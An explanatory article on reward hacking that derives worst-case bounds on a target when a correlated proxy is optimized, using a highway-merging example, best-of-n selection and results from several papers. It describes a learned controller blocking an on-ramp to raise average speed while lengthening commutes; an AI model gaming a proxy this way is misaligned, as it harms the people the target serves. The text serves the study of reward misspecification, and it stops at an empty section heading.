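# What the correlation between a proxy and its target guarantees when the proxy is optimized

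## What is the question, and which quantities does it involve?

A proxy is a quantity that people measure and reward because the thing they want is hard to measure. Test scores stand in for learning, and clicks for interest. In machine learning, the proxy is often a reward function, the numerical score that a training algorithm is designed to increase. People usually trust a proxy because its scores correlated with good results in past data. Optimizing the proxy then shifts behaviour toward whatever scores highest, including behaviour that was very rare in those data. The question is what the original correlation still guarantees after this shift. Much of this mathematical question has exact answers.

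*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a simulated highway where cars merge from an on-ramp. Most of the cars follow a standard model of human driving, and a learned controller sets the acceleration of a few automated ones. The goal is short commutes, but the controller is rewarded for average speed, which seems nearly equivalent. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway a little. Larger ones stopped the automated car on the ramp. Average speed rose, because the cars already on the highway far outnumber those on the ramp and no longer had to brake for merging traffic. But average commute time also rose, because the people on the ramp were stuck.

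Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) used the same simulator in *Correlated Proxies*, a paper for the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations. They first ran a controller that imitates ordinary human driving, and under it higher speed was correlated with shorter commutes. When they then trained on speed alone, the score for commute time (a negative number, in thousands, where higher is better) fell from −2.28 to −57.38. Training directly on commute time reached −0.93, so there was room to improve on human driving, but training on speed made commute times worse.

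### Five outcomes

The table reduces the highway to five outcomes, with hypothetical numbers.

| Outcome | Base share P | Proxy U (speed) | Target V (short journeys) | Optimized share Q | Density ratio w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion | 0.35 | −1 | −1 | 0.07 | 0.2 |
| Slow but steady flow | 0.10 | −1 | +1 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary traffic | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.4 |
| Light traffic | 0.35 | +1 | +1 | 0.35 | 1 |
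| On-ramp blocked | 0.05 | +2 | −2 | 0.50 | 10 |

The target V is the quantity people want, and the proxy U is the score the algorithm optimizes instead. Each assigns one number to each outcome. The base distribution P describes how often each outcome occurs before optimization, when the agreement between U and V is measured. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the reference policy (here, human driving) is the one that produces P.

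Both columns are in standardized units, which we get by subtracting the mean under P and dividing by the standard deviation under P. If average speed has a mean of 60 km/h and a standard deviation of 10 km/h under P, then U = 2 means 80 km/h. Each standardized column has mean 0 and variance 1, so the Pearson correlation r is the mean of the product UV under P. In the table, r = 0.35 − 0.10 + 0 + 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.40. The blocked ramp lowers the sum by 0.20, but it is too rare to make the correlation negative. The following sections use "second-moment agreement" to mean knowing the means, the variances and r, but nothing else about how U and V are related.

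Now the controller trains on speed, which changes the shares from P to Q but leaves every entry in the U and V columns the same. The mean of U rises from 0 to 1.26, which is the proxy gain a. The mean of V falls from 0 to −0.70, a negative target gain. The correlation, recomputed under Q, is −0.56.

The correlation between two quantities depends on their distribution, so speed and short journeys have no single correlation. In published traffic results, Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation for this proxy in 30 simulated runs of their own controllers, at an early and a late stage of training, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues found a clearly positive one under human-like driving. The correlation was positive in the other environments that Pan and colleagues tested, but training on the proxy still lowered the target in several of them, so a negative correlation does not fully explain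 such failures.

### The distance between P and Q

The density ratio w = Q/P is how many times likelier an outcome is after optimization than before. Its mean under P is always 1, because the shares in Q add up to 1. It also converts any average under Q into an average under P. Writing E_P and E_Q for the two means, every quantity X satisfies

E_Q(X) = E_P(wX).

In this sense, a policy is a reweighting of outcomes. The reference policy gives every outcome weight 1, and optimization raises some weights and lowers others.

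Two summaries of w come up often. The chi-squared divergence D² is the variance of w under P, which equals the mean of w − 1 under Q. For the table, D² is 4.39, and its square root D, which is used as the distance from the base, is about 2.10. The KL divergence is the mean of log w under Q, which is 0.95 for the table with natural logarithms. It is the usual measure in language-model training, where developers subtract a multiple of it from the reward to keep the model near its starting point.

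The chi-squared and KL divergences differ mostly in how much weight they give to rare outcomes that become common. The blocked ramp has w = 10, which enters the chi-squared average as 10 and the KL average as log 10, or about 2.3. At w = 100, the figures would be 100 and 4.6. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the same difference by noting that the KL penalty grows linearly in the log-ratio, log w, while the chi-squared penalty grows exponentially in it.

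### Reward hacking, formally

Reward hacking means optimizing a proxy and ending up with less of the target. It is easy to recognize but hard to define. In the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) named two difficulties. The first is deciding what makes a proxy reasonable. Someone who optimizes the exact negative of the target will lower the target, but nobody would say that a good proxy had failed. The second is deciding how poor the result must be to count as reward hacking, since a policy trained on an imperfect score will rarely be the best possible one, and often that is fine.

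A reference policy settles both, in two definitions from Laidlaw and colleagues:

- A proxy is *r-correlated* with respect to a reference policy if its correlation with the target, over the states and actions which that policy visits, equals r, and r is above zero.
- *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy that is optimal for an r-correlated proxy has a lower mean target reward than the reference policy.

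Correlation is required because designers write a reward with some typical range of behaviour in mind, or fit it to data from such behaviour. The threshold also has a practical meaning, since a designer whose optimized policy does worse than the reference policy would have done better not to optimize.

In the table, a policy that is optimal for speed always blocks the ramp and has a target mean of −2, so it counts as reward hacking. The distribution Q moves only part of the way toward that policy. It still qualifies under the slightly looser definition in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026), which includes any policy optimized for the proxy that does worse on the target than the reference policy.

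By this definition, a policy that barely beats a poor reference policy does not count as hacking, however much better it could have done. The definition also allows r to be as small as 0.01, but meeting it does not establish that so weak a correlation guarantees anything useful.

Laidlaw and colleagues rejected two older criteria for a good enough proxy as too strict. One assumes a uniform error bound, meaning that proxy and target differ by at most some constant c at every state and action. Their means then differ by at most c under any policy. But c must be at least as large as the gap at the worst single outcome. In the table, the gap between U and V is 4 on the blocked ramp, and with c = 4 a proxy gain of 1.26 is compatible with a target mean of −2.74, which is lower than any outcome in the table. In realistic cases, the gap can be arbitrarily large in some states. Commute times on a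 blocked ramp keep growing for as long as the simulation runs, while average speed stays within ordinary limits. A correlation can accommodate such gaps because it weights each outcome by its share under P.

The other is "unhackability", which *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines for two reward functions relative to a set of policies. The functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in the set in opposite orders, and unhackable if there is no such pair. Speed and short journeys are hackable relative to any set that includes both light traffic and the blocked ramp.

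The main theorem is that unhackability is almost impossible. Over the set of all stationary policies (those that choose actions from the current state alone), two unhackable reward functions must rank every policy identically, unless one of them gives all policies the same value. The argument is simplest where policies may be mixed at random. Suppose two reward functions are unhackable and neither gives all policies the same value. Then some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. A mixture of the two chooses the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. Any other policy has the same value as the mixture at one λ under the first reward and at one λ under the second. If these two λs differ, the mixture halfway between them beats the policy under one reward and loses to it under the other, which contradicts unhackability. So the two λs are equal for every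 policy, and the two rankings are the same.

The theorem does not apply to finite lists of policies. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom never reverses the true ranking of two cleaning plans. A proxy that counts only the attic does, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. But if the robot may act at random, the first proxy can also reverse the true ranking. Cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy value of 0 and a true value of 1. Cleaning the attic with probability ½, and otherwise nothing, has a proxy value and a true value of ½, so the proxy prefers the worse plan.

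Skalse and colleagues themselves call the definition "arguably too strict", partly because it is symmetric, so it also counts behaviour with a low proxy value and a high true value, which an optimizer is unlikely to come across. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) later adopts the definition based on correlation and describes it as less strict.

### How far a mean can move

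One inequality carries most of what follows. Let X be any quantity that depends on the outcome, with mean m and standard deviation s under P. Then

|E_Q(X) − m| ≤ s · D.

In words, moving from P to Q shifts the mean of X by at most its standard deviation times the distance D.

The proof is short. Since E_Q(X) = E_P(wX), and since w has mean 1 under P, the shift is

E_Q(X) − m = E_P((w − 1)(X − m)),

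which is the covariance of w and X under P. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds a covariance by the product of the two standard deviations, in this case D and s. To see why, suppose neither is zero, and divide w − 1 by D and X − m by s, so that both have mean square 1. The mean square of their difference is 2 minus twice the mean of their product. A mean square cannot be negative, so the mean of the product is at most 1. The same step with the sum in place of the difference gives at least −1. Multiplying back by D and s gives the bound.

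The proof also shows that the bound is exact only if X = m ± (s/D)(w − 1), which makes X a linear function of the density ratio w. This is because the mean square of the difference is zero only if the two rescaled quantities are equal at every outcome that P allows, and the mean square of the sum is zero only if each is the negative of the other at those outcomes.

In the table, s = 1 for both columns and D = 2.10, so the limit is 2.10. The proxy mean rose by 1.26 and the target mean fell by 0.70, both within the limit. A target whose mean fell by the full 2.10 would have to be linear in w. With mean 0 and variance 1 under P, its values from top to bottom would be 0.38, 0.38, 0.29, 0 and −4.29, and its mean under Q would be −2.10.

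We can also reach equality by choosing the policy to fit the quantity. One such policy has the ratios w = 1 + U/2, which are 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. Now D = 0.5 and the proxy is linear in w, so its mean rises by the full 0.5. This gentler policy still raises the blocked ramp's share, but only from 0.05 to 0.10, and it raises the target by 0.20.

The inequality does not involve the proxy. By itself, it limits the damage from any policy at distance D, whatever the policy optimizes, but it can never guarantee an improvement. That requires the correlation between the proxy and the target. The extreme target just described, with −4.29 on the blocked ramp, has a correlation of −0.60 with U, so anyone who knows that the true correlation is +0.40 can rule it out. Laidlaw and colleagues use r by applying the same Cauchy–Schwarz step to U − rV, which gives a lower bound on the target gain.

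### Worst cases under known averages

A moment problem is the task of finding the worst case that known averages allow. These averages, called moments, can be of a quantity, of its square, or of a product of quantities. Suppose the average delay on a road is five minutes, and nothing else about the delays is known. At most one driver in twelve can be waiting an hour or more, because a larger share would push the average above five minutes by itself. This bound is tight, meaning that some admissible case attains it. If one driver in twelve waits exactly an hour and the rest do not wait at all, the average is five minutes. This case need not be realistic to show that a better bound requires more information than the average, such as the variance.

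With a proxy, the target is unknown, so we fix P, Q and U and consider every target that has mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r with U under P. The guaranteed gain is the lowest mean that any of these targets has under Q. Liu and colleagues solve for this minimum and find that the worst target is a linear function of the density ratio and the proxy. The V column of the table is one admissible target for r = 0.40, but others have a lower mean under Q. The guaranteed gain is therefore the most that someone who knows only the target's mean, variance and correlation with U under P can count on, not a forecast of the actual gain.

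The problem has a sensible answer only if Q stays within the outcomes that P covers. If human drivers had never blocked the ramp, the target value of blocking it could be −2 or −2,000,000 without affecting the mean, the variance or r. Liu and colleagues point out that the constraints don't restrict the target value at such outcomes, so the worst case is unbounded below. If Q gives any probability to such an outcome, the distance D is infinite and the mean-shift inequality gives no bound.

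All of this assumes that training a policy changes how often outcomes occur, but not what each outcome is worth. For sequential tasks, Laidlaw and colleagues start from an identity that expresses this assumption. A policy's average discounted reward equals the mean of a fixed reward function over the policy's occupancy measure, which is the share of discounted time the policy spends in each state and action.

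The premise can also fail because the outcomes are described too coarsely, even when the policy doesn't interfere with the measurement. Suppose that "on-ramp blocked" covers both two-minute and all-day stoppages, and that human drivers cause only the short kind while the trained controller causes the long kind. The value of that row then changes between P and Q, so the premise fails for this table. Splitting the row in two restores the premise, but the all-day stoppage then has a base share of zero, so the correlation measured under human driving puts no limit on how bad it can be.

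## What do means, variances and a correlation guarantee about the options a proxy ranks highest?

Many optimizers only select the options that score highest on a proxy. For example, an admissions office takes the applicants with the highest test scores, and a developer samples sixteen answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest reward. In both cases the density ratio w depends only on how an outcome ranks on the proxy. Suppose the office knows the means, the variances and the correlation r of test score and later performance among all applicants, but not the shape of either distribution. Unless r is exactly 1, the office has no guarantee that the applicants it admits will perform better than the average applicant, and they may perform much worse.

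### Bounds from a mean and a variance

In the best-known bound of this kind, at most a share 1/t² of outcomes can lie t or more standard deviations from the mean. Bienaymé (1853) and Chebyshev (1866) discovered this independently, according to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Chebyshev inequality in probability theory*. According to van Eekelen's *A generalized moment approach to sharp bounds for conditional expectations* (2024), Chebyshev also posed the general problem of finding the best such bound from a mean and a variance, and his student Markov solved it with continued fractions. Interest in the problem revived only in the 1950s and 60s, when mathematicians found a different method, duality.

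Duality replaces a search over distributions with a search over simple functions. Let X have mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose we want to know how often X can reach some positive value t. Take any quadratic f that is never negative and is at least 1 from t upward. The mean of f is then at least the probability that X reaches t, and we can compute that mean from the mean and variance of X alone. In 1960 Marshall and Olkin, in *A One-Sided Inequality of the Chebyshev Type*, did this for several variables at once and looked for the f with the lowest mean. For a single variable the best choice is

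f(x) = ((1 + tx) / (1 + t²))²,

and its mean is 1/(1 + t²). So at most one outcome in five can lie two or more standard deviations above the mean. No smaller number would be correct, because a distribution with a fifth of its outcomes at 2 and the rest at −½ has mean 0 and variance 1.

Every admissible function thus gives an upper bound, and every admissible distribution gives a value that can occur. If the lowest upper bound equals the highest possible value, the bound is tight. Isii showed in 1963 that the two are equal when the mean and variance are known. *Maximizing the expected range from dependent observations under mean-variance information* (Papadatos, 2014) gives the theorem for one variable, which states that the highest possible mean of h(X) equals the lowest mean of any quadratic that lies on or above h everywhere.

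Scarf brought worst cases of this kind into business decisions in 1958. A newsvendor has to order papers before learning the day's demand, and knows only the mean and variance of demand. Scarf found the demand distribution that makes a given order most costly, and then the order for which this highest cost is lowest. Such a calculation needs a ceiling on unmet demand, which Bertsimas, Natarajan and Teo (2004), in *Tight Bounds On Expected Order Statistics*, derive in a few lines. If demand has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the vendor orders z papers, the mean shortfall is at most

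½ (μ − z + √((μ − z)² + σ²)).

With a mean of 100, a standard deviation of 30 and an order of 140, the ceiling is 5 papers a day. A demand of 90 on nine days out of ten and 190 on the tenth reaches this ceiling. Worst cases in moment problems often have only two or three distinct values because, by a classical theorem, if we know m averages, we need only consider distributions with at most m + 1 values.

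### Averages within a selected group

Selection raises a slightly harder problem, because it concerns the mean of a quantity within a chosen group. For an event A, let 1_A equal 1 at outcomes inside A and 0 elsewhere. The mean of g(X) given A is

E_P(g(X) · 1_A) / P(A).

Finding the worst case over P is a linear-fractional program, because the objective is a ratio of two linear functions of P. In a 1995 discussion of moment problems in decision theory, Smith pointed out that the standard method does not apply directly and suggested solving a series of ordinary moment problems instead.

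Van Eekelen turns the ratio into a single linear problem with a change of variables. Multiply every share in P by α = 1/P(A). The rescaled shares add up to 1 inside A, so the conditional mean is now a plain weighted sum of g over A. The known averages remain linear constraints too, since each rescaled average must equal α times its known value, with α as one more unknown. The dual problem is then to find the lowest number λ for which some combination M of the known-moment functions (here a quadratic) meets these conditions:

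- M has a mean of at most 0 under P.
- M is at least 0 outside A.
- M is at least g − λ inside A.

If such an M exists, the conditional mean is at most λ. The conditions ensure that M is at least (g − λ) · 1_A at every outcome, so the mean of (g − λ) · 1_A is at most 0. Dividing by P(A) gives the bound.

For example, let X have mean 0 and variance 1, and let A contain all outcomes x ≥ −1. Take M(x) = (x² − 1)/2. Its mean is 0, it is positive below −1, and it exceeds x − 1 by (x − 1)²/2. So λ = 1, and the outcomes in A average at most 1. A distribution with half its outcomes at 1 and the other half just below −1 comes arbitrarily close to this bound. In general, for a threshold τ standard deviations below the mean, the outcomes above the threshold average at most 1/τ standard deviations above the mean. Mallows and Richter gave this bound in 1969, and van Eekelen confirms with a dual argument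 that it is tight. For a threshold at the mean or above it, he finds no finite bound.

The picture is simpler when we know the probability q of the event. The density ratio is then 1/q inside A and 0 outside. Its mean square is q · (1/q)² = 1/q, so its variance is 1/q − 1, and the distance from the base is

D = √((1 − q)/q).

Now the mean-shift inequality applies directly. If X has mean m and standard deviation s under P, then

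|E_P(X | A) − m| ≤ s · √((1 − q)/q).

Equality holds only if X is linear in w, which here means that X has one value throughout A and another outside it. The Mallows–Richter bound also follows, because the one-sided inequality above implies that at least a share τ²/(1 + τ²) of outcomes lies at or above a threshold τ standard deviations below the mean, and at that share the square root equals 1/τ.

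Statisticians use the same inequality to bound how far discarding suspicious data can shift a mean. *A Unified Approach to Robust Mean Estimation* (2019) finds that conditioning on an event of probability at least 1 − ε shifts the mean by at most 2√ε standard deviations. By the exact formula, discarding 1 percent of the outcomes shifts the mean by at most 0.10 standard deviations, while keeping only that 1 percent can shift it by as much as 9.95. The second bound is 99 times the first because the two groups' deviations from the overall mean, weighted by their sizes, must cancel.

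### Keeping the top share

In top-fraction selection, A contains the share q of outcomes with the highest proxy scores. The correlation now comes in through a decomposition of the target:

V = rU + √(1 − r²) · Z.

The remainder Z has mean 0 and variance 1 under P and is uncorrelated with U. We can define it this way for any target with |r| below 1. Taking means within the selected group gives

E_P(V | A) = r · E_P(U | A) + √(1 − r²) · E_P(Z | A).

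With r above zero, the first term cannot be negative, since the top scorers average at least as high on U as everyone together. But without knowing the shape of U, we cannot say that it is larger than any particular positive number. The second term can be as low as −√(1 − r²) times D. The lowest possible target gain is therefore

−√((1 − r²)(1 − q)/q).

Some cases come as close to this number as we like, but none reaches it, because the top scorers' mean on U is above 0 whenever U varies.

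| Share kept, q | Distance D | Lowest gain, r = 0.4 | Lowest gain, r = 0.9 | Lowest gain, r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.00 | −0.92 | −0.44 | −0.14 |
| 1/10 | 3.00 | −2.75 | −1.31 | −0.42 |
| 1/100 | 9.95 | −9.12 | −4.34 | −1.40 |
| 1/1,000 | 31.61 | −28.97 | −13.78 | −4.46 |

These lower bounds on the target's average change are all negative, and they get worse as selection gets stricter. If U and V were jointly normal with r = 0.9, keeping the top tenth by proxy would raise the target's average by 1.58 standard deviations, but the means, variances and correlation alone allow it to fall by 1.31. The bounds improve slowly as the correlation rises. Limiting the possible loss to a tenth of a standard deviation when keeping the top hundredth requires r to be about 0.99995.

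We can build a near-worst case from the earlier highway example, where the proxy is average speed and the target is short journeys. Suppose a pile-up closes the road in one hour out of 10,000.

| Kind of hour | Share | Proxy U | Target V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-up | 0.0001 | −100 | −90 |
| Ordinary, very slightly faster | 0.1000 | 0.011 | −1.30 |
| Ordinary, very slightly slower | 0.8999 | 0.010 | 0.154 |

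Up to rounding, both columns have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The correlation comes almost entirely from the pile-ups, when speed and journey times are both terrible. In ordinary hours the speeds are nearly the same, but the slightly faster hours have worse journey times. Keeping the fastest tenth selects exactly the second row, with a target mean of −1.30, against the limit of −1.31. If the pile-ups were a quarter as common and twice as extreme, the target mean would be even closer to the limit.

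Putting all the variance into a rare event is a standard technique in this field. Papadatos describes a version, due to Bertsimas, Doan, Natarajan and Teo, in which a random vector has any chosen means and covariances but equals its mean with probability 1 − ε, where ε can be as small as we like. The numbers in the highway table are contrived, but the pattern is plausible. A reward function that reliably recognizes gibberish can correlate strongly with quality in data that contain some gibberish, even if it ranks the readable answers badly.

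### The best item of 1,000

With a finite list, the strictest selection keeps one item. Setting q = 1/n in the formula for conditioning on an event gives Samuelson's inequality: in any list of n numbers, none lies more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from the mean. (The standard deviation here divides by n, not n − 1.) An item reaches this limit when all the others are equal. For 1,000 items, the limit is 31.6 standard deviations. The economist Paul Samuelson published the inequality in 1968 in "How Deviant Can You Be?". Edmond Laguerre had derived an equivalent bound in 1880 while studying the roots of polynomials, but did not notice what it implied for means and standard deviations.

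Suppose the proxy and target, both standardized over the 1,000 items, correlate at r = 0.99. The highest proxy score is 3.24, the expected maximum of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution. If the proxy and target were jointly normal, this item's expected target value would be 0.99 × 3.24 = 3.21.

The gaps between proxy and target limit how low the top item's target value can be. The mean of (U − V)² is 2 − 2r, or 0.02, so the squared gaps of all 1,000 items add up to 20. A single item can account for nearly all of that total, so its gap can be close to √20, or 4.47, but no larger. The top item has a proxy value of 3.24, so its target value can be no lower than 3.24 − 4.47 = −1.23.

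A target comes within a hundredth of this limit if the top item has a target value of −1.23 and the other 999 items lie exactly on the line V = 1.0045U + 0.0045. Up to rounding, V then has a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.99 with U. The only item off the line is the one that the selection picks, and removing it would raise the correlation to exactly 1.

The worst case here is less severe than the −4.46 in the table for top-fraction selection, because the table also covers top scorers whose proxy scores are barely above average. Even so, a proxy score of 3.24 guarantees an above-average target value only if r exceeds about 0.995.

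A correlation is an average over the whole list, so it gives very little information about any one item. With r = 0.99, a gap of 4.47 would be very unlikely for an item picked at random, but picking by proxy score favours items whose score is high by mistake. Whether such mistakes occur at the top depends on how the proxy's errors arise, which cannot be determined from the correlation.

### A fixed threshold

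Many decisions use a fixed threshold instead of a fixed share. For example, a developer might release every answer that scores at least two standard deviations above average. The second moments do not determine how many answers will pass, so there is no longer a lower limit.

If r = 0.99 again and every passing answer has a proxy score of exactly 2, the mean of (U − V)² is still 0.02, and nearly all of it can come from the passing answers. When a share q of answers passes, the gap between their proxy score and their target mean can be close to √(0.02/q). Their lowest possible target mean is about −2.5 when one answer in 1,000 passes, −12 when one in 10,000 does, and −139 when one in a million does. The means, variances and correlation don't set a minimum for q, so the target mean of the passing answers has no lower bound.

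The same happens for every r below 1 and every threshold at or above the mean. Van Eekelen's general duality theorem assumes that the event's probability stays above some positive number for all admissible distributions, but here the probability of passing the threshold can shrink toward zero. Requiring X to have a symmetric, single-peaked distribution doesn't restore a finite bound on his conditional mean for such thresholds if we otherwise know only the mean and variance. If the threshold is below the mean, at −τ, at least a share τ²/(1 + τ²) of outcomes passes, so the target mean of those that pass cannot be lower than −√(1 − r²)/τ. The exact worst-case mean is higher than this bound.

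Recording the pass rate solves the problem. If a share q passes a threshold t, then the passing answers average at least t on the proxy, and the decomposition of V gives a target mean of at least

rt − √(1 − r²) · √((1 − q)/q).

With r = 0.99, t = 2 and a pass rate of 2.3 percent (about what a normal distribution would give), the guarantee is 1.98 − 0.92 = 1.06. It has become positive because the threshold and the pass rate together provide information about the upper end of the proxy's distribution that the second moments do not.

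### Drawing n and keeping the best

Best-of-n draws n outcomes independently from P and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its density ratio depends on an outcome's percentile rank u, the share of P with a lower proxy score. The winner has rank u or below only if all n draws do, which happens with probability uⁿ when there are no ties. Differentiating gives w = n · uⁿ⁻¹. The top-ranked outcomes become nearly n times as common as before, while the median outcome almost disappears if n is large. The mean square of w is n²/(2n − 1). Subtracting 1 gives (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), so

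D = (n − 1)/√(2n − 1).

By the mean-shift inequality, the winner's expected proxy score is at most D standard deviations above the mean, whatever the distribution. Gumbel (1954) derived this ceiling in *The Maxima of the Mean Largest Value and of the Range*, and Hartley and David (1954) derived it with the calculus of variations in *Universal Bounds for Mean Range and Extreme Observation*. Both papers appeared in the March 1954 issue of the *Annals of Mathematical Statistics*. Neither was about proxies, but their ceiling on an expected maximum equals D, the distance of best-of-n from the base.

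The condition for equality identifies the distribution that attains it. The score must be linear in w, so

U = (n · uⁿ⁻¹ − 1)/D.

For two draws, this is linear in the percentile rank, so the proxy is uniformly distributed. Balakrishnan and Balasubramanian connect the two-draw bound with a known characterization of the uniform distribution in *Equivalence of Hartley—David—Gumbel and Papathanasiou bounds and some further remarks*. For 1,000 draws, the extremal distribution is very lopsided. Its scores run from −0.045 to 44.7, and only about 0.7 percent of outcomes score above the mean. Papadatos (2018) finds a similar power law for a related problem in *Optimal moment inequalities for order statistics from nonnegative random variables*. He also shows that if we know only the mean of a nonnegative quantity, its expected maximum over n draws can come arbitrarily close to n times that mean.

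| Draws n | Distance D, also the ceiling on the proxy gain | Proxy gain if U is normal | Lowest target gain, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.56 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 1.13 | 1.03 | −0.49 |
| 16 | 2.69 | 1.77 | −1.17 |
| 100 | 7.02 | 2.51 | −3.06 |
| 1,000 | 22.34 | 3.24 | −9.74 |

The last column comes from the argument for top-fraction selection. The proxy gain can be arbitrarily close to zero, and the remainder Z can fall by as much as D, so the lowest possible target gain is −√(1 − r²) times D. In a similar near-worst case, rare disasters produce the correlation, and among ordinary outcomes the target falls steeply toward the very top of the proxy's ranking.

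Best-of-1,000 has a smaller D than keeping the top thousandth (22.3 against 31.6) because it selects less strictly. The winner of 1,000 random draws falls outside the top thousandth of P about 37 percent of the time.

For large n the ceiling grows like √(n/2), while the expected maximum of normal draws grows far more slowly. *Gaussian Extreme Values* (Nobel, 2023) gives an upper bound of √(2 log n) standard deviations for that maximum, which is 3.72 for 1,000 draws. *On the asymptotic behavior of the expectation of the maximum* (Correa and Romero, 2021) gives a short proof of Downey's older result that, for any fixed distribution with finite variance, the expected maximum divided by √n tends to zero. The distribution that reaches the ceiling must therefore change with n. If a developer keeps the same proxy and base distribution while increasing n, the expected maximum will eventually fall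 far below the ceiling, but the variance alone doesn't determine when.

The formula for D also assumes that the draws are independent. Selection can be more severe if a system generates candidates so that they differ from one another. The winner is one of the n draws, and each draw follows P, so selection can make no outcome more than n times as likely as it is under P. Because w is at most n and has a mean of 1, its mean square is at most n, so D ≤ √(n − 1). For sixteen draws, the ceiling rises from 2.69 to 3.87.

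Bertsimas and colleagues describe a case that reaches this higher ceiling. They draw all n numbers without replacement from a population with one number at √(n − 1) and the rest at −1/√(n − 1), so the maximum is always √(n − 1). Samuelson's inequality also holds with equality for this population.

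## What is guaranteed when the policy's distance from the base distribution is known?

In the previous section, the proxy gain a could be close to zero, which is partly why the lowest possible target gain was negative for every kind of selection. A developer can usually measure a by running the optimized policy and averaging its standardized proxy scores. If the developer also knows the distance D, the guaranteed target gain can be positive. Suppose the proxy is normally distributed and correlates with the target at r = 0.9. Keeping the top tenth of outcomes by proxy score then raises the target by at least 0.52 standard deviations, whereas the means, variances and correlation alone allowed a fall of 1.31.

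### A first lower bound

The first bound of this kind is Theorem 5.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues. For any policy that stays within the outcomes that P covers,

E_Q(V) ≥ (a − √(1 − r²) · D) / r.

The proof applies the mean-shift inequality to the quantity U − rV. Under P, this quantity has mean 0 and variance 1 − 2r² + r² = 1 − r², so moving to Q can raise its mean by at most √(1 − r²) · D. Its mean under Q is a − r · E_Q(V). Therefore

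a − r · E_Q(V) ≤ √(1 − r²) · D,

and rearranging gives the theorem.

Since rV is the best linear prediction of the proxy U from the target V, U − rV is the part of the proxy that the target does not linearly predict. Optimization can raise this part by only a limited amount. If the proxy rose by more than that, the target must have risen too.

In the highway example from the first section, r = 0.40, a = 1.26 and D = 2.10, so the bound is −1.65. The target actually fell by 0.70. The bound is tighter than the −2.10 that the mean-shift inequality gives without any information about the proxy, but it is still well below zero, so it does not guarantee that the target improves.

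### Why a weak correlation does not help

A worse proxy gives a weaker guarantee, even though the bound divides by r. A smaller r increases the penalty √(1 − r²) · D, and if the penalty exceeds a, the numerator is negative and dividing by a small r makes the bound more negative. With a = 1 and D = 1.5, the bound is 0.38 at r = 0.9, −0.60 at r = 0.5 and −4.92 at r = 0.1.

Laidlaw and colleagues address the puzzle in their Lemma A.2. The mean-shift inequality, applied to the proxy itself, gives a ≤ D. Replacing a by D in the theorem shows that the lower bound can never exceed

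((1 − √(1 − r²)) / r) · D.

The factor in front of D is 0.05 at r = 0.1, 0.27 at r = 0.5 and 0.63 at r = 0.9. For small r it is about r/2. A weak correlation therefore gives a large guarantee only if the policy moves very far from the base distribution and converts nearly all of that distance into proxy gain.

The paper describes this result as showing that the lower bound "decreases as a function of r", which is a slip, since the factor increases with r. The lemma also only limits how large the bound can be. To see how the bound itself behaves, hold a and D fixed and differentiate with respect to r. The derivative is

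(D/√(1 − r²) − a) / r²,

which is positive for every r between 0 and 1 because D is at least a. So for a given policy, a stronger correlation always gives a better bound.

### The exact worst case

Liu and colleagues found the lowest target gain that is consistent with r, a and D:

r · a − √(1 − r²) · √(D² − a²).

They derive it with Lagrange multipliers, but the previous section's decomposition, V = rU + √(1 − r²) · Z, allows a shorter proof. Taking means under Q gives

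E_Q(V) = r · a + √(1 − r²) · E_Q(Z),

and the worst target is the one for which Z falls furthest. The mean-shift inequality would let Z fall by D. The limit is tighter than that because Z is uncorrelated with the proxy. To use this fact, split the density ratio in the same way as the target:

w − 1 = aU + W.

The coefficient of U is a because the proxy gain is the covariance of w and U under P. The rest, W, is uncorrelated with U, and its variance is D² − a². Since U and Z are uncorrelated, the term aU has no effect on the mean of Z, so

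E_Q(Z) = E_P(WZ) ≥ −√(D² − a²)

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If D is larger than a, equality holds when Z = −W/√(D² − a²). This Z has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with U, so it defines an admissible target:

V = rU − √(1 − r²) · W/√(D² − a²).

The bound is therefore tight. If D equals a, then W is zero and every admissible target gains exactly r · a.

The formula splits the squared distance D² into two parts. The first, a², comes from moving toward outcomes with higher proxy scores, which poses no risk to the target as long as r is positive. The second, D² − a², comes from changes in the distribution that are uncorrelated with the proxy, and these changes lower the worst target.

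In the highway example, the exact worst case is −1.03, compared with −1.65 from the first bound. The last column of this table gives a target that attains −1.03.

| Outcome | Proxy U | Density ratio w | Original target V | Worst target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion | −1 | 0.2 | −1 | −0.65 |
| Slow but steady flow | −1 | 0.2 | +1 | −0.65 |
| Ordinary traffic | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Light traffic | +1 | 1 | +1 | 1.09 |
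| On-ramp blocked | +2 | 10 | −2 | −2.75 |

Congestion and slow but steady flow have the same value in the last column because the worst target depends only on an outcome's proxy score and density ratio. The blocked ramp has the highest proxy score, but its density ratio is far higher than its score alone would explain, so its worst target is very low.

Liu and colleagues fix the target's variance at an exact value, so the set of admissible targets is not convex and the standard duality theorems do not apply. They instead separate the target's constant and proxy components from the rest, as in the proof above. The known mean and correlation determine those two components, and the variance then restricts the rest to a sphere. A linear function on a sphere has no stationary points other than its maximum and minimum, so their solution must be the global minimum.

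Both bounds are in standard deviations of the target under P. Someone who doesn't know that standard deviation can still tell whether a gain is guaranteed, because the target's mean and standard deviation only shift and rescale the result. Liu and colleagues note that, for the same reason, these two numbers do not affect which policy has the best worst case.

### The same result as a sum of angles

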